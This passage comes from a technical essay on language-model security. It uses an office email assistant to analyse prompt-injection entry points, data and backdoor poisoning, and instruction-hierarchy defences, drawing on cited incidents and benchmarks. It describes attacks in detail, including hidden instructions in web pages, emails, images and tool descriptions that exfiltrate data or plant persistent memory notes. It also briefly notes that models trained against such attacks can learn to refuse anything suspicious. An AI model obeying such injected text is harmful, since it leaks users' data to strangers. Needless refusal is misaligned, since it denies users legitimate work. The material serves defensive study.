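| Downloaded weights | The publisher, and anyone who can replace or imitate the file | Weights |

Outsiders usually reach the context window by indirect prompt injection, a term that Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Like the candidate with the hidden line in their CV, the attacker plants an instruction in something the application is likely to read, then waits for the application to load it while handling a user's ordinary request. The attacker needs no account, and any tool the model calls runs with the user's access rights.

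In August 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Brave put the instructions in a comment on Reddit, where anyone can post. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in their mailbox, and posted both as a reply to the comment.

An attacker can use email in the same way. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a single email. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The recipient's software would then automatically request the image, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

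Text can also arrive inside a picture, and the user who uploads the picture may not know the text is there. In August 2025, Trail of Bits, another security firm, made images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once the harness had shrunk them for the model. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues had already hidden instructions in images and sound recordings in 2023. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, warns that developers commonly treat text extracted from an image as neutral and handle it like a user's prompt.

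Tools bring in two kinds of text. The first is the result of a call. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, which studies agent security, demonstrated an attack that used a hostile bug report filed in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the project's owner asked an agent to look through the bug reports, the agent copied information from the owner's private projects into the public one. The tool had correctly returned the report the agent requested.

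The other is the tool's description, which the harness puts in the context window before the tool runs. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also included instructions to read the user's private login key and pass it as an extra argument, which the programming assistant Cursor followed.

Another agent's message can also carry a stranger's text. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote an email that made an email assistant copy the email's hostile instructions into its own replies. An assistant that received such a reply could pass the instructions on. Even if the second assistant's owner trusts the first one's owner, that trust doesn't protect against instructions that neither of them wrote.

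Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the routes exist in real products but not how often criminals use them. The closest case for the system prompt was a real intrusion. According to tianpan.co (2026), an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' machines into the Amazon Q Developer extension, an assistant for programmers. The release had 964,000 installations and stayed available for two days, and only a syntax error in the attacker's text prevented damage. Users had no reason to distrust the instruction's source, since it came with the product.

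### Entry points that change the weights

Many suppliers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. This is useful for teaching it a house style, but it also lets customers change the weights that make the model refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

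Training data is open to far more people, because developers collect much of it from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed number of documents was enough to poison a model. If an attacker instead needed a fixed percentage of the training text, large models would be very hard to poison.

The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). They mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.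 For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent.

Anyone can publish 250 web pages, so this finding makes training data a realistic entry point for an attacker with few resources. The attacker still has to get the pages into the developer's collection and past its filters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to plant. The experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model forward invoices in response to a trigger, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

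An attacker can tamper with downloadable weights directly, without interfering with training. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original developer's. Ma and colleagues also mention malicious models on public sites that got past security scans. A developer can check that a file comes from the right publisher, but this doesn't help if the publisher's own training data was poisoned.

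### The email assistant's six entry points

The assistant has no fine-tuning interface and exchanges no messages with other agents by design. At run time, outside data enters it in six places.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Route for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Mail body | Anyone who has the manager's address | Indirect |
| Attachment | Anyone who has the manager's address | Indirect |
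| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post on the site | Indirect |
| Chat | The manager, or someone using the manager's account | Direct |
| Saved notes | The assistant, under the influence of whatever it has read | Indirect, with a delay |
| System prompt | The software company, or someone who breaks into its systems | Direct, after a break-in |

In the mail-server metric, "direct" describes how data enters a program. The harness has a function that reads each of the six places, so all six are direct entry points. The model receives its text from those functions, so it is an indirect entry point behind all six.

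Strangers can reach the model through the mail body, attachments and web pages without logging in. The manager's 60 outside messages a day come to about 1,200 in a month of 20 working days. The 40 internal messages a day aren't necessarily safe either. When a colleague forwards a supplier's email, the supplier wrote the text but the sender's address belongs to the firm, so an analyst who sorts mail by sender would treat the text as internal.

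The tool descriptions and the system prompt form one entry point in the list because the software company wrote both. If the company later adds a calendar tool from another publisher, that publisher's tool description becomes a seventh entry point, and calendar invitations from strangers become an eighth.

Data can leave the assistant through outgoing mail, chat answers and saved notes. It can also leave when the assistant fetches a web page, because the request sends the page's address to the site's server. If an attacker persuades the model to request an address that ends with the figures from a rival's quote, the server's owner receives those figures. The web tool is therefore an exit point as well as an entry point, even though it is meant only for reading. The harness may not block such a request. According to tianpan.co, harnesses often check only whether a tool's argument has the right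 form, and a web address with stolen figures in it is still valid.

### How a web page can reach a later session

The saved notes let an attack outlast the session in which it began. Suppose the supplier's price list contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling any assistant to save a note that the firm sends copies of all quotes to a certain address. On Monday the manager asks for the price comparison. The harness fetches the page, the model reads the sentence and calls the note-saving tool, and the harness stores the note. The manager still receives a good comparison.

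On Thursday the manager asks the assistant to forward a competitor's quote to the site foreman. The assistant doesn't visit the price list this time, but the harness loads the saved notes at the start of the session. The model reads the firm's supposed policy in them and adds the supplier's address to the message, which goes out without anyone's approval.

The note is easy to overlook. At 40 tokens, it would be 4 percent of the saved notes and 0.2 percent of a 20,000-token context window. The harness also wrongly records the assistant as its author. Removing the sentence from the web page on Tuesday wouldn't help, because the assistant has already saved a copy.

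Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in September 2024. Text from an untrusted website planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations, including those in new sessions, to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked the method used to send the data out.

The software definition correctly treats the notes as an untrusted data item because the harness reads them back in, whether or not a stranger can open the file. An analyst who asked only who has permission to edit the file would have listed only the assistant.

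### One context window and the SAP precedent

An analyst could have listed the assistant's entry points with the methods used for Courier and Cyrus. The harness is ordinary software, so an analyst can read its code to find the functions that bring data in, then trace who can write that data. The analysis gets harder after the text has entered, because all six entry points lead into one context window, and the model can use the same five tools whichever text it follows.

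*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing) applies the attack-surface metric to a program with a similar lack of internal divisions, a component of NetWeaver, the business software platform from the German company SAP. The component opened one channel, a network socket, and used no stored data. All of NetWeaver's code ran with the same privilege, so privilege couldn't distinguish one function from another.

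Manadhata and colleagues therefore estimated damage potential from the source of each function's input. SAP's staff had already listed possible attacks on the component and rated their severity. The average severity was 5 for attacks that required a caller to pass in data, 3 for those that required data from storage, and 1 for those that required data from another system. The researchers converted these averages into weights of 35, 18 and 1.

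A function that takes two pieces of data from its caller and makes three requests to another system then has a damage potential of

2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73

If all users of the platform can call the function, the effort is 1 and it contributes 73 to the attack surface. If only other components can call it, the effort is 18 and the contribution falls to about 4. SAP's developers restricted access this way in the third version of the component by making one public interface internal. The total still rose from 4,687 to 5,298 because they had also added features.

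An analyst can weight the email assistant's entry points by source in the same way, but shouldn't copy SAP's numbers. Other systems were the least dangerous source of input for the SAP component, but they bring the assistant mail and web pages from strangers. The assistant's caller is usually the manager, so the ranking would probably be nearly reversed.

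## Why counting entry points says little about a model that accepts any text

The six entry points show where a stranger's text can get into the email assistant. The list stays the same if the software company replaces the language model with one that obeys hidden instructions far more often. Attack-surface measurements count the places where data enters a program but leave out how the program responds to particular data, which is where most of a language model's risk lies.

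### Two models with the same attack surface

Under the formal definition, ⟨M, C, I⟩, a bare model on its supplier's server, without a harness, has one function in M, which receives tokens and returns tokens. C contains one network connection. I is empty because the model stores nothing between requests. A second model behind the same interface has the same three sets.

The two models' attack surfaces have the same parts, so comparing the sets can't rank them. Manadhata and Wing's Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because it requires everything except the surfaces to be equal, and these models differ only in their weights. A numerical comparison can't rank them either, because both functions have the same privilege and require the same access rights.

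GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after the harmful fine-tuning is a real pair of this kind. Measuring the attack surface of the bare model would give the same result both times, because users still send text and get text back in the same way.

The metric ignores code quality in ordinary software too, but that matters less for a mail server because a developer can restrict its many entry points one at a time. A bare model always has a single entry point, so translating a letter, summarizing a contract and choosing which tool to call all go through the same function. Howard feared that developers would use this design to cheat the measure, but a language model has it for legitimate reasons.

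Measuring positions inside the program, as Munaiah and Meneely did with call graphs, wouldn't distinguish the two models either. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, every token passes through every layer in the same order. Two models with the same layers therefore have the same graph, whatever they learned in training.

### The number of possible inputs

Suppose that a model knows 100,000 different tokens and reads a prompt of 1,000. Each position can hold any of 10<sup>5</sup> tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

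(10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000</sup>

The supplier's 12,000-token attachment is one of 10<sup>60,000</sup> possible attachments of that length, and all of them appear as one item on the entry-point list. A tester who tried a billion prompts a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> prompts.

However, engineers can analyze ordinary programs that also accept enormous numbers of inputs, so the number of possible inputs alone can't be the problem. A program that reads a 1,000-byte file, for example, has to handle about 10<sup>2,408</sup> different possible contents.

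Software engineers can treat huge groups of inputs alike. For example, a login function that should accept between 1 and 64 lowercase letters has about 4 × 10<sup>90</sup> valid inputs, but a few lines of code can check the length and each character, and a programmer can prove that those lines reject everything else. The rest of the program then only has to be safe for short strings of lowercase letters. Nobody has a comparable rule for separating the prompts a model will handle safely from those it won't.

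### Inputs that a parser can check

The theory behind restricting inputs in this way is called language-theoretic security. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. The rules are the grammar, and the code that checks an input against them is the parser. A good parser accepts every valid string, rejects all others, and always finishes.

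How hard it is to check whether an input is valid depends on the grammar of its format. Checking the simplest formats, such as a login name, requires only a machine with a fixed number of states. Checking formats with nested parts, such as brackets within brackets, also requires memory to track what is still open. Some input languages can express any computation, so no general procedure can work out in advance what every input will make the program do. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep input languages well below that level of complexity.

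Developers often tried to stop SQL injection by searching user input for forbidden patterns, but these patterns can only describe the simplest class of formats, so they can't fully describe SQL, which allows nesting. Recursive queries, added to SQL later, made it able to express any computation. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues recommend instead defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for that part alone.

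They also describe an attack as a program that the attacker writes as input. If a format is complex enough, the code that reads it is in effect an interpreter, and whoever supplies the input is programming it. They therefore claim that nobody can secure a system in practice unless its valid inputs are simple to parse.

The email assistant fails this test. Its harness can parse the outer format of a message, such as the sender, date and list of attachments, but the content can validly be any text in any language. "Please copy this address on all quotes" is a normal request when the manager types it and an attack when a supplier hides it in a price list. No grammar can distinguish the two because the words are identical.

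The part of the theory about undecidable problems doesn't literally apply to a model with a fixed context window and a limit on the length of its reply. Such a model always stops, so a tester with unlimited time could run it on every prompt. In practice, no tester has unlimited time, and nobody has written down which texts the model should refuse to act on.

### Text as a program

Howard and colleagues called data that a program can interpret an "executable" and the code that interprets it an "eval function". An eval function matters for its side effects, such as changing a file, rather than its return value. Their examples of eval functions include browsers, mail programs, databases and scripting engines.

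They described a typical worm as an attack in which the attacker ships an executable inside a carrier, such as an email, a program on the target machine extracts it, and an interpreter runs it. The attack on the assistant's saved notes follows the same pattern. The price list is the carrier, the hidden sentence is the executable, and the harness and the model together extract the sentence and carry it out.

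A bare model only returns text, so it isn't an eval function in this sense. It becomes an unreliable one when combined with a harness that carries out its tool calls. A scripting engine executes every valid script, whereas the assistant ignores most of the commands it reads, including the dozens in a supplier's terms and conditions, such as "notify us of any damage within seven days". An attacker therefore can't count on any particular message working, but can send another.

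The larger difference is that an assistant's developer cannot turn off the dangerous feature without losing the useful one. Howard and colleagues give formal meanings for familiar security advice, and "turn off macros" means eliminating an eval function for one type of data. This works because a word processor can distinguish a macro from the text of a letter. Turning off a model's ability to follow malicious written instructions by removing its ability to follow any would also stop it from following legitimate ones.

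The closest thing to such a switch may be a model that never learned to follow instructions in general. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes tests of JATMO, which fine-tunes a base model for a single task. An automated attack kept altering hostile prompts until one worked. The single-task models followed such prompts much less often than ordinary instruction-following models, but still did so sometimes. Models that wrote better summaries also tended to be easier to hijack.

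### Whether some prompt always works

Manadhata and Wing's metric sets the probability that a function contains an exploitable flaw to 1. Several theoretical results are relevant to how realistic this assumption is for a language model.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness. They then write the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

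P = αP<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)P<sub>+</sub>

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but the theorem requires it to be above zero. The bad component must also have an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, whatever text comes before. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable, meaning that each sentence the bad component produces must, on average, raise the log-odds in its favor by more than β.

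Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about this many sentences:

length = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt consists of sentences that the bad component would be likely to write. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from a badly behaved source, so the model continues the text as such a source would.

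Suppose that log 1/α is 20, so the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and that β is 10. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 0.7 of a sentence more. Generating a thousand replies and picking the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

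They also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B, a chat model. They fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original began to express the same attitudes after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A system prompt that encouraged good behavior delayed this by about one sentence. Disagreeable opinions are mild misbehavior, though, and the experiment doesn't show that three sentences would make a model forward a firm's quotes.

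The assumptions are also stronger than they look, because a model can give every bad sentence a tiny probability without containing a component that stays bad however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for such a component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Their scores apply to single sentences, while many harmful replies are harmful only as a whole. In a conversation, the model's polite answers count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text.

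Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion without scoring single sentences. They split a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query that wraps it, such as a request to explain the concept inside an imaginary world. The attacker may change only the wrapping. Su and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some wrapping will get harmful text out of a model even after safety training. One assumption is that the training leaves harmful replies possible, so this proof wouldn't cover a model that had lost the ability to produce them either. They don't regard safety training as futile, and their change to the standard training method improved resistance to jailbreaks on two benchmarks.

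A third result doesn't depend on what the model learned. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask whether every output of a network has some input that produces it. They prove that this is almost always true of transformers like GPT-3, where "almost always" means for all weights except a set of measure zero. The reason lies in a standard building block, which normalizes its input x, applies a function f, and adds the original input back:

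g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

The normalization LN keeps its output within fixed bounds, so f can shift x only by a limited amount. The block produces an output y if some x equals y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so a classical fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists.

That solution is a list of real numbers, but a user can enter only tokens. With 1,000-token prompts and no randomness, a model can give at most 10<sup>5,000</sup> different replies, far fewer than the 10<sup>10,000</sup> possible replies of 2,000 tokens, so such prompts can't produce every reply. But an attacker needs only one of the many replies that would do the damage. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that their proof gives no efficient way to find the input.

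Together, these results make a probability of 1 a sensible assumption for a developer who faces attackers with plenty of time. They don't show that a particular attacker will succeed with a particular email. And if the probability is 1 for every model, it can't help anyone choose between models. Suppose a hostile email works one time in 10 against one model and one time in 10,000 against another. Both models get the same score because anyone can email the firm, even though an attacker would on average have to send a thousand times as many emails to succeed against the second.

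### Filters and narrower formats

If the model has to accept any text, a developer can put a filter in front of it, behind it, or both. A filter usually has to run fast and use little compute, so it analyzes a text less thoroughly than the model does. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a request in a cipher or spreading it over several harmless-looking messages.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes an earlier proof by Ball and colleagues. The proof uses cryptography to construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, although a more powerful model with access to a secret key can read the harmful request. It covers a worst case and doesn't show that everyday attacks are so well hidden.

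Dutt and colleagues also tested several commercial and open models wrapped in filters. As the filters checked more candidate replies, the rate of harmful replies fell at first, then leveled off above zero for every model and type of filter. But the researchers used keywords to identify harmful replies, so the remaining cases could include refusals that merely mentioned a dangerous subject, and the true minimum rate may be lower or higher than the measured one.

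A filter must also read its input the same way as the program it protects. Sassaman and colleagues describe a security certificate that listed several website names. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, read only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. For the same reason, the doctored images from Trail of Bits would get past a filter that inspects only the full-size picture.

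Using the model itself as the filter would narrow this gap, but the filter would then have the model's weaknesses.

A narrower input format avoids the problem where the task allows it. Suppose the building firm's suppliers had to submit quotes through a form on which each line has an eight-digit product code, a four-digit quantity and a seven-digit price. There would still be 10<sup>950</sup> possible quotes of 50 lines, but the harness could reject any product code that isn't in a catalog. A supplier could lie about a price but would find it very hard to write an instruction in product codes. However, the assistant could no longer tell the manager whether the supplier's terms include delivery, because the terms are free text.

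*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes a format that keeps the free text but adds a cryptographic signature to each segment of the prompt. Software outside the model can then verify who wrote each segment and that nobody has forged or altered the developer's instructions. The model still reads every segment, so the signatures don't ensure that it will ignore instructions in an untrusted one.

In *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) urge model suppliers to accept lists of numbers as prompts in addition to text, because customers can tune the numbers more precisely to a task. They argue that this needn't make the model easier to copy. But it would give users part of the numerical input space that Jiang and Haghtalab's proof relies on, and a person reviewing such a prompt would have no words to read.

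### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter a model's decision. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends research in this direction because, in image recognition, defenses against specific attacks led to an arms race and provable guarantees were eventually more productive. Images also have natural limits to use, such as how far an attacker may alter the brightness of each pixel. A small change is harder to define for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

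Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a bound for a system that makes a definite decision, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. If R is the expected probability that the decision survives a small change to the input, and V is the system's vulnerability to attacks that make only such changes, then

V ≤ 1 − R

With an R of 0.98, the vulnerability is at most 2 percent. But R is hard to find, because under Maloyan's assumptions, the share of attacks that fail in testing tends toward a number at least as high as R. If 98 percent fail, R could still be 0.80, which would guarantee only that the vulnerability is at most 20 percent. A tester who used 0.98 as R would claim a guarantee that the tests hadn't provided.

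Other certificates work by brute force. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. A procedure called erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, and so on until it has removed 20. It rejects the text if the filter flags any of the 21 versions. One version is the original request, so the procedure is guaranteed to reject the text if the filter flags that request on its own. There is no guarantee for harmful requests that the filter misses, and checking 21 versions makes it more likely that harmless text is rejected.

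If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in the text, the number of versions grows very quickly. In a 420-token email, there are about 10<sup>34</sup> ways to choose which 20 to remove.

Even if such a certificate were practical to compute, it would not fit the email assistant well. It covers only small changes to an original text, but a stranger who writes to the office manager composes the whole message, so there is no original to compare it with. Maloyan's proof is also limited to small changes. For attacks that go beyond them, the thesis offers a model fitted to experimental results but no guarantee.

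## Giving instructions different levels of privilege inside a model

An operating system can limit what a program does without analyzing its code. The processor has at least two modes, and only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the privileged one. In the other mode, the processor blocks certain instructions. To open a file, a program has to send a request to the kernel, which checks the program's account against the file's permissions and allows or refuses the request. An attacker who takes over the Cyrus mail server therefore doesn't control the whole machine.

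A context window does not enforce privilege levels, because nothing in the model checks whose tokens led to a tool call. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compares this to a computer on which every instruction runs in kernel mode. It proposes training models to rank the sources of their instructions and follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

One proposed ranking puts the developer's system prompt first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and the results of tool calls. The model should follow lower-ranking instructions that don't conflict with higher ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for one dollar. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranking one, or refuse to answer if it can't continue otherwise.

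This kind of training doesn't add a component that can block a tool call, so the comparison with an operating system holds only as far as the model reliably follows the ranking.

### Working down the ranking

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from OpenAI, states the rule more precisely, ranking the sources from most to least privileged as system, developer, user and tool. "System" here means the company that supplies the model. The software company behind the email assistant is the developer, so its system prompt ranks second.

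The rule starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranking. Each source's instructions allow some responses and exclude the rest. If any of the responses still available satisfies the next source, the model keeps only the responses that do. If none does, it ignores that source's instructions. In symbols, B<sub>i</sub> is the set of responses left after source i, and C<sub>i</sub> is the set that source i allows:

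B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if this set contains any response, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to compare the supplier's quote with the price list and reply. The supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant could respond in four ways:

- A: compare the prices and reply
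- B: compare the prices, reply, and forward the inbox
- C: forward the inbox and do nothing else
- D: do nothing

The outcome depends on whether the system prompt forbids forwarding mail without a request from the manager.

| Source | Responses it allows | Left if the system prompt has the ban | Left if it has no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Software company | A and D with the ban, all four without it | A, D | A, B, C, D |
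| Manager | A, B | A | A, B |
| Email | B, C | A | B |

With the ban, no remaining response satisfies the email's instruction, so the assistant ignores it and chooses A. Without the ban, B satisfies both the manager's instruction and the email's. Taken literally, the rule then requires the assistant to forward the inbox, because nobody of higher rank has forbidden it.

A software company can't list every harmful thing a stranger might ask for, so researchers usually add a further condition. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) treats tool results only as information for the user's task, so new instructions in them have no authority, even if the model could follow them and still finish the task. Under either condition, the email's instructions don't count in the calculation,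 and the assistant has no reason to choose B.

However, ignoring all instructions in email is too strict for an assistant that answers email. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of someone outside a company emailing to ask when it will release its next model. An assistant asked to summarize new mail should only report the question, but one asked to respond to new mail should treat it as a request to act on, which may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details.

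An assistant has to judge which requests in an email its instructions cover, because the email's privilege level alone doesn't determine this. If a manager says "deal with the supplier's message", that instruction probably covers a request in the message to confirm the delivery address, but not a request for the whole inbox. A kernel doesn't have to make this judgement, because an administrator has already set the permissions on each file.

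### Training a model to follow the ranking

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of generated examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

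Wallace and colleagues reported that training a model to rank instructions by privilege raised its robustness by up to 63 percent on their main tests, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training data, such as jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without training, was much less effective. The trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

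Later training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high score. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the instructions are too complicated, even if it has learned the ranking. If another model assigns the scores, it may score subtle conflicts incorrectly. The model in training may also learn to refuse anything suspicious, which can earn a high score but makes it useless.

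Guo and colleagues designed the IH-Challenge training tasks to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple higher-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. A short program checks only whether the response follows the higher-ranking instruction, so its result remains valid whatever text goes into the blank.

An attacker model writes a message to fill in the blank. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the response passes, and revises the message, up to a limited number of times. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that pass. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder because it has to beat a model that keeps improving.

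Some tasks penalize needless refusal. In one, the higher-ranking message contains a password and a statement that it isn't confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails. Robustness scores alone don't show why these tasks are needed. When Guo and colleagues left them out, average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

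With all the tasks included, the training changed GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as follows.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Robustness against people who kept refining their attacks | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Robustness on OpenAI's own prompt-injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Difficult science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71 | 66 |
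| Score for a response style that users prefer | 46 | 40 |

The gains extended to tasks quite unlike the training data. The training tasks contained no email agents, yet the trained model obeyed none of the injected instructions in OpenAI's prompt-injection test, which includes attempts to make an agent send malicious email. This suggests that the model had learned something general about ranking sources.

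The test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score doesn't mean that prompt injection was impossible. People who could adapt their attacks succeeded on about 12 percent of the IH-Challenge tasks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

The two chat scores fell slightly, by five and six points, even though Guo and colleagues had mixed some writing and tool-use tasks into the training to prevent such losses.

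### How well other models follow it

McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, the user asked for something that the system prompt prohibited. In others, a tool result contained text meant to change the model's answer or actions. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. On average, the models handled 84.6 percent of the user conflicts correctly and 69.6 percent of the tool conflicts.

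| Model | User conflicts (%) | Tool conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning effort | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |

Tool conflicts matter more than user conflicts for the email assistant, because strangers reach it through tool results and the manager is usually not an attacker. A buyer who judged Grok 4.20 by its score on user conflicts would overestimate it. Replacing Qwen 3 235B with Claude Opus 4.6 would leave the assistant's six entry points unchanged but raise the score on tool conflicts from 5.4 to 100 percent.

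The average for tool conflicts combines trivial demands with dangerous ones. Models did worst when the injected text tried to change the format or language of an answer, resisting only 49.8 percent of the time. They resisted 80.3 percent of attempts to make them disclose information and 77.7 percent of attempts to make them take an unauthorized action. The average therefore understates how well models resist the dangerous demands, but a failure rate of about one in five would still be far too high for a model that reads email from strangers.

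A warning about tool results in the system prompt helps some models much more than others. Without one, Grok 4.20 scored 31.0 percent and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 31.6 percent. With a detailed warning, Grok scored 88.9 percent and Nova 35.2 percent. A developer can add such a warning with almost no effort but has to test it on the model being used.

Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Astra also resisted 99.79 percent of instructions hidden in third-party content, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate thus fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of 18.

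These are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real break-in. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about the Sol figures. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may be less resistant to attackers who work differently.

### More ranks than four

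The four ranks are too coarse for many organisations. An email from the firm's owner and an email from a stranger both reach the assistant as tool results, so they have the same rank. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could handle finer distinctions. They attached a number to each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted.

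Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. In a typical coding task, the model has to write a short program and gets 12 instructions about style, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. Some of these contradict each other, and about half are overridden by an instruction with higher privilege. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models, at 42.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4 percent.

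The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and for coding tasks the program must also work. With six winning instructions, a model that satisfied each one 86 percent of the time, independently, would pass only about 40 percent of tasks (0.86<sup>6</sup> = 0.40). But the benchmark contains no attacks. The conflicts are open and the labels are correct, so the models failed under easier conditions than a hostile email would create.

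More reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5 percent without reasoning to 60.9 percent at the highest setting tested. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant and raised the number of levels from 6 to 12. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model.

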